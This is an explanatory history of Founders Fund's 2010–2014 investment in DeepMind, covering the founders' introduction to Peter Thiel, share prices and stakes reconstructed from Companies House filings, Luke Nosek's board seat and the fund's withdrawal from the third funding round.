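# Founders Fund's investment in DeepMind and Luke Nosek's seat on its board, 2010–2014

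## How Founders Fund came to invest in DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can do. Their first large investor was Founders Fund, a San Francisco venture capital firm that buys shares in young companies to sell later for much more. The fund agreed to invest at the end of 2010, and one of its partners, Luke Nosek, joined the board early the next year. Founders Fund was DeepMind's largest early owner. It still held more shares than any one of the three founders when Google bought the company, according to the British company filings used in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

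### The company and the firm

In 2010 DeepMind had no product, no revenue and no plan to have either soon. Hassabis was a 34-year-old neuroscientist who had once ranked second in the world at chess for his age group. At about sixteen he had written the software for Theme Park, a computer game that sold more than five million copies. After university he had started a games studio, Elixir, which did only moderately well. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that the company failed because Hassabis demanded too much of its engineers.

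In a 2009 lecture, Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and warned that people might not be able to control it. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that this lecture led to DeepMind. All three founders thought the technology was dangerous. Suleyman, the third founder, has defended building it by saying that the goal was to reduce the harms and keep the benefits.

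Few investors took any of this seriously. AI programs of the time could not reliably recognize a cat in a photograph. Hassabis proposed to combine reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, with deep learning, which uses layered networks loosely modelled on the brain. A prominent AI researcher told him the idea was "just nonsense", according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter that draws on Mallaby's book.

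Peter Thiel started PayPal, the online payments company, with Max Levchin and Nosek in 1998 and ran it until eBay bought it for $1.5 billion in 2002. In 2004 he became Facebook's first outside investor, paying $500,000 for 10.2% of the company, and in 2005 he launched Founders Fund with Nosek and another PayPal colleague, Ken Howery (Wikipedia's *Peter Thiel* gives this chronology). Nosek's great success at the fund was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. He pressed his partners to invest in it and then to keep investing. According to Mallaby, he then looked for another Musk and made several bets on far-off technology before he met Hassabis.

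### How a venture fund works

A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money, which pension funds, universities and rich individuals commit to a fund for about ten years. The firm's partners pick the companies, charge a yearly fee and keep a share of any profit. Ferriss, one such outside investor, put money into Founders Fund in about 2008 and told Mallaby he did not know whether any of it had ended up in DeepMind.

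A fund usually receives preferred shares for its money. If the company sells for a low price, preferred shareholders typically get their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid, and if it sells for a high price, they can convert to ordinary shares. A large investor often asks for a board seat too. Young companies seldom pay dividends, so the fund usually earns nothing until the company is sold or goes public. Most of these investments fail, but the fund can lose only what it put in, and a single company that returns fifty times its cost can make up for all the others.

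These calculations make a company like DeepMind a less absurd investment than it would seem to a bank, because a fund can accept a tiny chance of success if the potential return is large enough. But a fund eventually has to cash out, and DeepMind's founders themselves thought AGI was decades away.

Founders Fund was also more willing than most firms to back ideas that nearly everyone thought foolish. At most venture firms the partners vote, and a few doubters can block a deal. Thiel thought voting would fill the portfolio with companies nobody objected to, when the profits in venture capital come from a handful of improbable ones. So he let individual partners act on their own conviction, according to a passage Ferriss read out from Mallaby's book. Under that rule, DeepMind needed only one partner who believed in it strongly, even if the rest were sceptical.

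### The Singularity Summit and the chess conversation

DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through a small community of people who already expected machines to overtake human beings. The community met each year at the Singularity Summit, named after the supposed moment when machines become able to reprogram themselves. Thiel had paid for much of the Summit. A news report reposted by Chess Daily News calls him a principal backer of an earlier Summit and describes him, at 39, using his wealth and fame to draw attention to what was at stake in AI.

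Legg knew this world. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, he took Hassabis to the Summit in August 2010 and introduced him there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and a leading figure among self-described Rationalists. Yudkowsky then introduced both men to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel.

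Thiel gave a party at his house after the event. Hassabis described it to The Sunday Times in 2020, in an interview reported by CNBC and, that December, by The Million Dollar Way's *Rambling* (2020). He expected to have about one minute with Thiel in a crowd of hundreds, most of them with something to sell. He had read that Thiel played chess, so he decided not to mention his company and to ask him why chess is such a good game.

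Hassabis's own answer was that the creative tension of chess comes from swapping bishops for knights. Players commonly count each piece as worth three pawns, but they move very differently. A bishop can cross the whole board in one move but always stays on squares of the same colour, while a knight moves only a short distance at a time but can reach every square and jump over other pieces. A player must therefore keep judging whether the position favours swapping one for the other. By Hassabis's account, in the copy of CNBC's report on Coggle, the idea was new to Thiel and led to a proper meeting.

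That meeting took place the next day. All three founders attended, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), and this time they talked about the company.

Accounts differ on several details. Hassabis told The Sunday Times that he had spent months planning his minute, but told The New York Times that he had prepared for a year. Metz and colleagues place the chess talk in a living room of Thiel's San Francisco town house, above the Palace of Fine Arts, with a chessboard on view when Hassabis walked in. CNBC's report has a "California mansion" and no chessboard. Mallaby, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the chess talk happened at the conference and that Thiel responded by inviting Hassabis to his house the next day. In that version, the real pitch would have taken place at the house, after the chess talk.

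These differences don't change the outcome, and they are to be expected in a story Hassabis has told for more than ten years. Yudkowsky's role matters more. In the Sunday Times version, Hassabis is one stranger among hundreds who gets noticed only through his wit. If Yudkowsky had vouched for him, Thiel had a recommendation from someone whose views on AI he had reason to take seriously. Both accounts can be true, since an introduction at a crowded party may lead to no more than a minute's conversation. But the popular version, in which a remark about bishops and knights wins the investment, leaves out the help Hassabis had in reaching Thiel.

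Every version of the chess conversation, including Mallaby's, also seems to come from Hassabis alone. Mallaby's publisher, Penguin Random House, advertises more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, along with interviews with critics such as Suleyman. Thiel's side of the exchange is known only through Hassabis's memory of how Thiel reacted.

### Why Thiel and Nosek said yes

Thiel has given a reason for investing that is unrelated to chess. He told Mallaby that a missionary entrepreneur tends to have a single company inside him, and that for Hassabis this was the one that would build AGI. Mallaby explained to Ferriss that Hassabis would have been happy to pursue AGI at a university, but founded a company because that was not possible. Investors prize such people, he said, because they do not give up when the work goes badly.

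This is a judgement about Hassabis, and an investor in 2010 had little else to go on. Thiel recalled it long afterwards, when Hassabis's career had borne it out, and may well remember his reasons as tidier than they were. Earlier evidence at least supports his account. For years before the party, Thiel had donated money and given speeches to get AI taken seriously, so he already believed the subject mattered and had only to be persuaded that these three were the people to back.

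The account of Nosek's reasons comes from Mallaby, who describes him as puppyishly enthusiastic, falling for founders and then being impossible to hold back. Mallaby says Thiel was interested but kept his distance, while Nosek "has got both his arms around Demis". He credits Nosek with getting the deal through the firm.

Hassabis remembers a quicker and simpler process. In a 2017 talk at Google's London campus, he said that Thiel decided to invest during the first meeting. Founders Fund did not commit its money until December, four months after the Summit, so Thiel may have decided in August but continued to argue with his partners, and over the terms, through the autumn.

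### London or Silicon Valley

The main remaining disagreement was over where to base the company, which Thiel wanted in Silicon Valley. Hassabis said in the same talk that Thiel had not by then invested outside the United States, and perhaps not even outside the West Coast. He also said Thiel saw the Valley as having an almost mythical power and believed a big technology company could not succeed anywhere else. Hassabis was hedging and speaking from memory, so this is weak evidence about Thiel's investment record. Founders Fund also backed Spotify, a Swedish company, so any rule it had against foreign companies was flexible.

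"Eventually we convinced him that there were good reasons to be in London," Hassabis said. Press reports of the talk do not give those reasons. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis did less persuading and simply told the fund that he would not move to California. Thiel and the other partners, who by this account knew little about London, balked. Nosek then offered to fly over for the board meetings.

That offer probably helped more than any argument about the merits of London. Venture investors like their companies close by so they can keep an eye on them, and a partner willing to cross the Atlantic several times a year largely meets that need. The offer also meant that the firm would learn about DeepMind largely through the partner who had most wanted the deal.

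The founders were stubborn despite their weak bargaining position. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis had "no plan B" because he knew of nobody else crazy enough to put serious money into an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away.

### What other money there was

Hassabis had dealt with London investors in the late 1990s, when he was raising money for Elixir. A self-described venture capitalist took him to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader because he was good at chess. By 2010 more people in London were willing to fund start-ups, but hardly any would fund a research project with nothing to sell.

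The closest he had come to a real investor was David Gammon, an angel investor who put his own money into young companies. Gammon had spent 17 years in investment banking before setting up Rockspring, his family's investment company, in 2002. He later served a term as a non-executive director of DeepMind, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *David Gammon HonFREng*. He also chaired Frontier Developments, a computer games company, so he knew the industry Hassabis had come from.

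Gammon said he was ready to invest on the condition that Hassabis and Suleyman come to his home and pitch to his wife, an artist, and their three sons. If they could not explain the company to the youngest, Cameron, they would not get his vote. The family voted unanimously in favor. Virdee tells the same story in *Three Big Ideas #60* and remarks that one unconvinced teenager might have set the company back. Hassabis told Mallaby that he could not have got DeepMind off the ground without Gammon, but that pitching to a fourteen-year-old was no way to treat a serious scientist.

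This was fairly normal for Gammon, who makes investment decisions with his family, according to *Overcome fear with collaboration*, The Invested Investor's profile of him. In it he says he asks three things about a company: whether the team can do what it proposes, whether anybody must have the product, and whether it can grow on a reasonable budget. DeepMind had no product and would turn out to need an enormous amount of money. Gammon was drawn instead by what he told Mallaby was AGI's deeply religious side, and he described the search for AGI as a search for "God's algorithm".

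The two backers who came forward in 2010 were a man who thought AGI might reveal the mind of God and a firm whose founder had been paying for conferences about the Singularity. Some accounts add Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, but he corrected this in a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, writing that he took no part in the first round and that his fund invested only in the second and third.

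Hassabis could insist on keeping DeepMind in London because Nosek was willing to travel, but he had no rival offer to help him negotiate for more money. In December 2010 he accepted a little over $2 million from Founders Fund in exchange for nearly half of the company.

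## What Founders Fund paid and what it received

British companies must report every issue of new shares to Companies House, the official register, and when Founders Fund invested in DeepMind they also had to list their shareholders once a year. These filings make it possible to calculate to within a few hundred pounds what Founders Fund paid for its first shares, but the price of its later purchases is much less certain.

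### When the fund bought its first shares

Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists allotments of new shares on 22 December 2010 and 25 February 2011, then none until that December. The first round was therefore over by the end of February 2011. Accounts of DeepMind's early funding often date the investment to 2011–2012, which combines two rounds.

Founders Fund almost certainly received its shares in February. Each DeepMind share had a nominal value (the token face value that British law requires) of £0.0001, so the number of shares can be calculated from the company's total share capital. On 22 December DeepMind split its existing shares into smaller ones and issued more, which brought the capital to £280.00, or 2.8 million shares. The investors in this first round, known as Series A, ended up with 2,996,998 shares, more than the whole company had in December.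 The February allotment raised the capital to £638.38, or about 6.38 million shares, an increase large enough to include all the Series A shares.

Hassabis accepted the offer in December, and the fund became a shareholder about two months later. It probably paid then, since investors usually pay when they receive their shares.

### The price and the shareholders

DeepMind's first annual return, the yearly filing that lists shareholders, describes the company as of 23 September 2011. The Series A shares had cost £0.5714 each. Founders Fund had bought most of them through its third fund, Founders Fund III, and two smaller companion funds.

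| Shareholder | Shares | Share of company | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund III | 1,799,861 | 28.2% | £1.03 million |
| Principals Fund | 639,259 | 10.0% | £365,000 |
| Entrepreneurs Fund | 32,878 | 0.5% | £19,000 |
| **Founders Fund, total** | **2,471,998** | **38.7%** | **£1.41 million** |
| Other Series A investors | 525,000 | 8.2% | £300,000 |
| **All Series A investors** | **2,996,998** | **46.9%** | **£1.71 million** |
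| Holders of all other shares | 3,386,754 | 53.1% | |
| **Whole company** | **6,383,752** | **100%** | |

The return is easy to misread because it lists each number of shares before the owner's name. A reader who assumes the number follows the name will credit each investor with someone else's shares, and the totals for each class of share won't add up.

Venture firms typically use a "principals" fund for their own partners' money and an "entrepreneurs" fund for money from company founders they know. If Founders Fund did the same, its partners supplied about a quarter of the £1.41 million themselves. Companion funds like these normally invest alongside the main fund in the same proportion for every company, so the partners' share does not necessarily mean they were especially keen on DeepMind.

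Multiplying the share price by the number of shares in issue after the round gives a post-money valuation of about £3.65 million. That includes the £1.71 million in cash the investors had just put in, so they had valued the company at about £1.9 million before the round. The company had no sales on which to base that figure, so it can only have come from bargaining.

### The claim that the fund bought nearly half

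Mallaby writes that Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind. The sum is right, since £1.41 million was just under $2.3 million at the late February 2011 exchange rate of about $1.61 to the pound.

The percentage is too high. The Series A investors together owned nearly half, or 47%, while Founders Fund owned 38.7%. Even if the other investors' 525,000 shares had not been issued, the fund would have owned only 42%. Most likely, somebody attributed the whole round's figure to its largest investor.

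The mistake makes the founders look as if they sold more cheaply than they did. A price of $2.3 million for 47% would have valued DeepMind at about $4.9 million, but the actual price valued it at about $5.9 million. The mistake also makes Founders Fund look closer to outright control. Hassabis owned 34.8%, only about four percentage points less than the fund, and together he and the other holders of non-investor shares still had a majority.

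### Voting and conversion rights

Those percentages match voting power only if every share carries the same number of votes. On 8 March 2011, less than two weeks after the February allotment, DeepMind filed new articles of association, which set out the rights of each class of share. Venture investors' preferred shares usually convert into ordinary shares one for one, at least initially, and carry as many votes as the ordinary shares they would convert into. If DeepMind's shares followed that pattern, Founders Fund had 38.7% of the votes from the start.

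British law requires more than half of the votes cast for everyday shareholder decisions and at least three-quarters for major ones, such as changing the company's rules, known as its articles. With 38.7%, the fund could not pass any decision alone, but it could block any major one. Hassabis could also block major decisions with his 34.8%.

Founders Fund also owned 82% of the Series A shares. Unless a company's articles provide otherwise, holders of three-quarters of a class can agree to change that class's rights, and the change binds the rest. The other Series A investors would therefore have had to accept any change to those rights that Founders Fund agreed to. Companies House received notice of a change to share rights on 19 December 2013, about five weeks before Google bought DeepMind.

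The right to convert matters most when somebody buys the company. Suppose the Series A shares gave investors the usual choice between getting their money back first and converting. If DeepMind had sold for £2 million in the summer of 2011, Founders Fund would have kept its preferred shares and recovered its £1.41 million, because converting would have brought it only about £770,000. In a £10 million sale, it would have converted and received £3.9 million. Both choices would have returned the same amount in a sale at £3.65 million, the post-money valuation, because each share would have sold for what the investors paid.

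This protection was worth having in 2011, when DeepMind could easily have ended in a cheap sale to a company that wanted its researchers. It was worth less with every later round, partly because the company's value rose far above £3.65 million. New investors also often insist on getting their money back before earlier ones.

### The later rounds

DeepMind issued shares on 28 December 2011, ten months after the first round, and four more times by 12 March 2012. Together these allotments look like the second round, Series B. In 2013 it issued shares on 28 March, 16 April, 14 June and 2 December.

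DeepMind's accounts show roughly how much it raised. British companies record what investors pay above the nominal value of shares as share premium, and the nominal value of DeepMind's shares was so small that share premium covers almost all the money it raised. Share premium was £16.7 million at the end of 2012, of which about £1.7 million came from Series A and the other £15 million from the second round. By the end of 2013 it was £41.4 million, so DeepMind raised another £24.7 million that year.

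Dividing the money raised by the number of new shares gives an average price of about £3.50 for the second round and about £5 for 2013. The second-round price was six times what Founders Fund had paid less than a year before. DeepMind still had nothing to sell, so the increase reflected what investors now believed about its research and people. At £3.50 a share, the company was worth roughly £37 million, compared with £3.65 million after Series A.

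Each time DeepMind allotted new shares to other people, the existing shareholders' percentage of the company fell. The new shareholders included Tallinn, whose fund finished with about 1%, and Elon Musk, who by Pulse's count held 505,051 shares at the time of the sale, or about 3%.

Founders Fund protected itself by buying more shares. It owned 4,490,487 when Google took over, 2,018,489 more than in 2011. The allotment lists at Companies House omit the buyers and prices. The fund reportedly refused to join the third round. If so, it probably bought all the additional shares in the second, as the last column of this table assumes.

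| Date | Shares in issue | Fund's stake without later purchases | Fund's stake with later purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2011 | 6.38 million | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| End of 2012 | about 10.6 million | about 23% | about 42% |
| 28 March 2013 | 12.10 million | 20.4% | 37.1% |
| 16 April 2013 | 12.56 million | 19.7% | 35.8% |
| 14 June 2013 | 13.09 million | 18.9% | 34.3% |
| 2 December 2013 | 15.51 million | 15.9% | 29.0% |
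| Sale, January 2014 | 16.41 million | 15.1% | 27.4% |

On this assumption, Founders Fund took nearly half of the second round, and its stake rose to about 42% in 2012. New shares diluted that stake in 2013, most of all in December, when DeepMind issued 2.4 million shares in one day. DeepMind issued about 900,000 more between then and the sale. These may have gone to employees using options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed earlier.

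If the fund bought some of its additional shares in 2013, its stake would have peaked lower and fallen more slowly, but would still have ended at 27.4%. Without the additional shares, the stake would have ended at 15.1%.

### An estimate of the total cost

At the second-round average of £3.50, the additional 2,018,489 shares would have cost about £7.1 million. With the £1.41 million spent in Series A, the total would be about £8.5 million, or roughly $13 million at the exchange rates of the time. If the fund instead bought all the additional shares in 2013, at about £5 each, the total would be £11.5 million, or $18 million. Both totals are estimates, but the Series A cost is calculated from the price and the number of shares in the annual return.

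Founders Fund probably paid more than £8.5 million. The averages are calculated as if investors had paid full price for every new share, but young companies also issue shares to founders and staff for very little. DeepMind evidently did this. Hassabis owned about 2.2 million shares in September 2011 and, by Pulse's count, 3,435,605 at the time of the sale. At £3.50 each, the additional 1.2 million would have cost him more than £4 million, which he probably did not have, since he had needed Founders Fund's money to get started.

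If Hassabis received all of his additional shares in the second round and paid almost nothing for them, the investors paid the whole £15 million for only about 3.1 million shares, at nearly £4.90 each. Founders Fund's total would then be about £11 million, even without any purchases in 2013. This is an extreme case, since Hassabis may have received some or all of those shares later.

The estimate could also be too high. Early investors sometimes negotiate a right to buy more shares later at the original price, and if Founders Fund had such a right, some of its additional shares may have cost only £0.57 each. It could also have bought shares from existing holders, perhaps at a discount, and those purchases would not appear in the share premium. No evidence has surfaced for either, so £8.5 million to £11.5 million remains the most reasonable range.

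Founders Fund's first purchase, in early 2011, was by far its best bargain. It paid £1.41 million, at most about a sixth of its total spending on DeepMind, for 55% of the shares it eventually sold to Google.

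## Luke Nosek on the board and the fund's influence

Luke Nosek became a director of DeepMind on 23 February 2011, two days before the company issued the first-round shares. He left on 24 January 2014, the day Google's directors took over. Companies House lists him as a venture capitalist with an address in San Francisco. Of the directors who served before the sale, only Hassabis was on the board longer.

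There is no known account by Nosek of those 35 months, and British companies don't have to publish their board minutes. The evidence for what he did consists of the register, one sentence from a DeepMind spokesperson, some press reports, and Mallaby's research, much of which comes from Hassabis.

### A director's powers and duties

The directors of a British company run it together, normally deciding by majority with one vote each. They approve budgets and large contracts and choose the chief executive. A single director can ask questions and inspect the accounts but can't give the staff orders.

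The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to keep to the company's rules, use independent judgement and reasonable care, and act in the way they honestly think most likely to make the company succeed for its shareholders as a whole. They must also avoid conflicts of interest, refuse benefits from outsiders, and tell the board if they have an interest in a deal it is considering.

A director owes these duties to the company, even if an investor put him on the board. Nosek could not lawfully help Founders Fund by voting for something that would harm DeepMind. Both usually wanted the shares to become more valuable, but their interests conflicted in a new funding round, because the company wants a high price for its shares and a fund buying them wants a low one. The law deals with this mainly through disclosure, and Nosek's colleagues knew whom he worked for. The standard rules for private companies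 also stop a director from voting on a deal in which he has an interest, though companies with venture investors often drop that rule.

Founders Fund itself had no duty to keep DeepMind in business. A shareholder can refuse to put in more money for any reason, including a selfish one.

### Did the founders always have a majority?

In a statement printed by Pulse, a DeepMind spokesperson said that Nosek had represented Founders Fund and that "the founders always held a board majority". The dates in the register don't support the claim of a constant majority if each director had one vote.

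| Period | Founders on the board | Other directors | Founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February to 23 December 2011 | Hassabis | Nosek, Gammon | 1 of 3 |
| 23 December 2011 to 11 June 2013 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Tallinn | 3 of 5 |
| 11 June 2013 to 24 January 2014 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Tallinn, Bart Swanson | 3 of 6 |

The founders outnumbered the other directors for about half of Nosek's time on the board. Hassabis was in a minority for the first ten months, and the two groups were equal in number for the last seven.

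The statement could still be true if DeepMind's articles gave founders extra votes, which British law allows. Hassabis would have needed three votes in 2011 to beat Nosek and Gammon, and the three founders would have needed one extra vote between them in 2013. A casting vote for the chairman would have broken a tie in 2013, but in 2011 two directors could outvote the third. DeepMind adopted new articles in early 2011 and filed several sets of resolutions over the following year. The Companies House index lists only the dates and types of these documents, so it doesn't show whether the founders had extra votes.

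The spokesperson may also have been thinking of the 3–2 board, which lasted longest, or may have counted Gammon as an ally of the founders. Suleyman had been company secretary since December 2010 and may well have attended the meetings in 2011, but as secretary he had no vote.

Being in the minority on the board in 2011 was probably less dangerous for Hassabis than it looks. Nosek and Gammon could in principle have dismissed him as chief executive, but to remove him from the board as well, they would have needed more than half of the shareholders' votes. All the Series A investors together had slightly less than half. Founders Fund had also promised when it started in 2005 never to remove entrepreneurs from their own companies, according to *No Rivals*, a history of the firm (Gabriele, 2025). The promise was a challenge to venture investors who removed founders, particularly Mike Moritz of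 Sequoia.

On 23 December 2011 Gammon left the board, and Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn joined it. Five days later DeepMind issued the first shares of its second round, at roughly six times the earlier price. The founders had much more bargaining power than a year before, and they may have used it to get their board majority.

Nosek's share of the board's votes fell from a third to a fifth, and then to a sixth when Swanson joined, while Founders Fund still owned more than a quarter of the company. From then on, the fund had more power as a shareholder and possible buyer of new shares than Nosek had as a director.

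### Tallinn and Swanson

Tallinn and Nosek each had one vote on the board, although Tallinn's fund ended up with only about 1% of DeepMind. A company doesn't usually give such a small investor a board seat for his money alone. Tallinn's experience at Skype and his worry about the dangers of AI gave the founders other reasons to want him.

Swanson's affiliation is less clear, because the register lists him only as an American executive living in Britain. But he joined on 11 June 2013, three days before DeepMind issued more shares, and Nosek and Tallinn had also joined just before share issues, so he probably represented one of the third-round investors. If so, investors held half the seats on DeepMind's last board before the sale.

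### Research and the question of a product

Thiel thought sitting on boards was generally a poor use of his partners' time. According to the passage of Mallaby's book that Ferriss read aloud, Thiel wanted start-ups to succeed or fail on their own, and thought an investor's skill lay in backing contrarian ideas, not in coaching founders. Nosek disagreed, and he had promised to travel to London for DeepMind's board meetings.

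In Mallaby's description of those trips, Hassabis influenced Nosek more than Nosek influenced him. Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek received "several thousand volts" of Hassabis's enthusiasm at each meeting and went home buzzing. His partners in San Francisco, who weren't exposed to that enthusiasm, remained sceptical. The AI researcher David Silver called Hassabis's ability to make people believe him the "Jedi mind trick", a phrase Blockworks quotes from the book.

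There is no sign that Nosek changed what DeepMind worked on. The founders had chosen AGI before they met him and were still pursuing it when they sold the company. He may still have had some effect, since a director can influence a company with a few questions that no biographer hears about. But Hassabis has complained freely about investors, and his known complaints about Founders Fund concern the other partners.

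Those partners wanted to know whether there would ever be a product. Mallaby says they asked harder questions in the second and third rounds, when the sums were larger. Hassabis found the product question exasperating. He told Mallaby that AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete, so anybody who asked which one DeepMind would sell had not understood what AGI was.

Founders Fund's partners did press for a product, but Hassabis refused and Nosek took his side. DeepMind had not launched anything by the time it was sold to Google. A more conventional director might have demanded a small commercial project to cover some of the costs, and Nosek probably helped the researchers more by not doing so than he could have with any advice. This is an inference from what didn't happen, since no vote or discussion on the point is public.

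Investors did affect how DeepMind presented its work, and perhaps which work it chose. By 2013 it was concentrating on a program that learned to play old Atari games such as Pong and Space Invaders from the pixels on the screen and the score, without being given the rules. The games were a good scientific test because they formed a small, closed world with a clear measure of success. They also made a good pitch to investors who had grown up with them, and according to Blockworks the program became the main selling point of the third round. Hassabis had designed games since his teens and may well have chosen Atari anyway. The pitch was aimed at investors in general, not Founders Fund in particular.

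### How Hassabis met Elon Musk

The fund's most useful contribution after its money may have been introducing Hassabis to Elon Musk. The two met at a conference organized by Founders Fund about two years after Thiel agreed to invest, according to Metz and colleagues. Hassabis then got a tour of SpaceX's headquarters.

Afterwards Musk and Hassabis had lunch in the cafeteria. Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed them there. Musk had not considered this and was speechless. He soon bought shares in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, breaking his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

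If the meeting was in late 2012, Musk probably bought his half a million shares in the third round, since the second had ended early that year. At the average 2013 price of about £5 a share, they would have cost him about £2.5 million, a tenth of what DeepMind raised that year.

Nosek championed SpaceX inside the fund and sat on DeepMind's board, so he was well placed to bring the two companies together. But Metz and colleagues mention only the conference, and they credit Hassabis with getting the tour. The documented connection is with the fund, and any part Nosek played in it is a guess.

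### Safety

DeepMind's interest in the dangers of AI did not come from Founders Fund. Mallaby told the writer Yascha Mounk that Hassabis and Legg first met at a lecture on AI safety. If anything, their worry helped bring in the investors, because the people who led the founders to Thiel shared it.

On the board, safety was more obviously Tallinn's concern than Nosek's. According to Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, he later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, which both address threats to humanity's survival. No published account credits Nosek with a safety measure at DeepMind or describes him opposing one. Metz and colleagues report that Hassabis and his co-founders demanded a ban on military use and an independent oversight board when the company was sold.

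### The promised $10 million

The clearest example of the fund's influence on DeepMind is its withdrawal from the third funding round. According to Blockworks, Hassabis was counting on $65 million from the round and had nearly completed it when Founders Fund went back on a promise to invest $10 million. The fund was the anchor investor, whose large commitment reassures other investors that the round is sound. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment.

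According to Mallaby, Nosek often assured Hassabis that the fund would support him and lead the next round. Nosek's partners then overruled him. Thiel's rule that partners could act on their own conviction had been enough to secure $2.3 million in 2010, but it evidently did not extend to $10 million.

Millicosm, reviewing the book, says that Thiel gave up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The share price did rise, from the 57p the fund paid in 2011 to the roughly £5 investors paid in 2013.

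Millicosm calls the second reason bizarre, since hardly anybody outside the field was thinking about AI in 2012, though Thiel's own circle was an exception. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students published a program that recognized everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind then bid for the three researchers' services. DeepMind dropped out early, and the price reached $44 million. By the end of the year, Metz and colleagues report, Google and Facebook were also trying to buy DeepMind. An investor who made his money by backing ideas that others dismissed could reasonably conclude that AI was no longer one of them. But this was a poor reason to stop, because the bidding also showed that large companies would pay a great deal for people like DeepMind's.

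Accounts differ on how completely the fund withdrew. Blockworks mentions only the broken promise, while Millicosm reports that Thiel abandoned further investment. Mallaby told Ferriss that the fund pulled out of leading the round but still invested some money. Perhaps it cancelled the $10 million and invested a smaller amount, in which case some of the shares it later held would date from 2013.

All three accounts rely on Mallaby, and neither Thiel nor Nosek has publicly given his side. The story is still believable, because Hassabis had no obvious reason to invent it and it fits the quarrels among the partners that Mallaby describes. Such promises are also usually not binding until an investor signs a contract to buy the shares.

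The episode shows how Nosek's two jobs could conflict. His partners were free to refuse the investment, but as a director he had to act in DeepMind's interest, and the company was planning around money he had said would come. If he knew his partners were wavering, he ought to have warned the board. It is not public how much he knew, or when.

The withdrawal also left the fund with a smaller stake than it could have had. At about £5 a share, $10 million would have bought roughly 1.3 million shares. If Founders Fund had bought those shares, rather than the replacement investor doing so, it would have owned about 35% of DeepMind at the sale instead of 27.4%.

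### The $65 million round

DeepMind raised much less than $65 million in its third round. Its accounts show £24.7 million of new share money in 2013, or about $39 million at that year's exchange rates. *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), which reconstructs the company's shareholders from its filings, gives almost the same figure, £25 million. Losing $10 million would not explain the gap, even if Hassabis had failed to replace it.

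He may have aimed for $65 million and fallen short. Or somebody may have mistaken the total DeepMind ever raised for the size of its last round. The three rounds together brought in £41.4 million, almost exactly $65 million at the exchange rates of the time.

### Did DeepMind nearly miss payroll?

Blockworks also says that the fund's withdrawal brought DeepMind close to missing payroll, which is hard to reconcile with the company's accounts. DeepMind had £13.7 million in cash at the end of 2012. Its accumulated losses grew by about £6.6 million in 2013, or £550,000 a month. At that rate, the cash would have lasted about two years without money from new investors.

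DeepMind may have spent more cash than it lost, because the cost of any computers it bought would appear in its losses only gradually. But even if it had spent twice as much as it lost, it could have paid its staff throughout 2013.

Moving the crisis around within the third round doesn't help much:

- **Late 2012**, when Thiel reportedly lost interest. DeepMind could have been short of money in the autumn only if new investors had paid in millions before the year ended, ahead of receiving their shares. It would also have had to spend nearly all of the £16.7 million it had raised by then, at a time when it was smaller than in 2013.
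- **March 2013**, just before the first shares of the round. It should have had about £12 million left.
- **November 2013**, just before the largest share issue of the year. It had already sold about 2.5 million shares since March, which at £5 each would have left it with around £20 million.

The end of 2011 fits better. DeepMind had raised only £1.7 million in its first round and issued no more shares for ten months. By the end of 2012 it had spent roughly £3 million of its investors' money. If it spent half of that in 2011, it had about £200,000 left at Christmas; if it spent only a third, it had about £700,000. It issued the first shares of the second round on 28 December, and issuing them between Christmas and New Year suggests that somebody was in a hurry.

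But that was the wrong round. Mallaby puts the fund's withdrawal in the third round, and Founders Fund may have bought nearly half of the second. Hassabis may have combined his memories of two real events, a shortage of cash in 2011 and a betrayal a year or more later.

He told Mallaby that it was "deeply scary" to be "getting close to a situation where you're going to run out of money", which also allows a milder reading. The chief executive of a company with no revenue could say that with a year's cash in the bank, especially if he had been hiring because he expected a promised $10 million. The account of a broken promise is therefore more credible than the account of a missed payroll.

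Hassabis was already tired of investors, whose questions he called "inane". After the scare, he went back to an email from Alan Eustace, a Google executive, asking whether he had time to talk.

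## The sale to Google and the fund's return

Eustace emailed Hassabis because Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had given him Hassabis's name that morning. In the email, which Blockworks quotes, Eustace wrote that his job was to assemble teams to work on AI and that Page thought Hassabis was doing revolutionary work.

Page had probably heard about DeepMind from Musk. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, that Musk described the company to Page a few weeks after having lunch with Hassabis in 2012. According to Millicosm, Musk was bragging, and this may have prompted Google to buy DeepMind. If so, Founders Fund owed its profit partly to its own conference, where Musk and Hassabis had met.

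### Why the founders sold

Google became interested in DeepMind at the end of 2012. In 2013, Page told Hassabis that he could spend his career trying to build a company like Google, or he could join Google and use its resources to build AGI. Hassabis thought that was a pretty good argument. He was also tired of raising money, especially after Founders Fund withdrew its promised $10 million.

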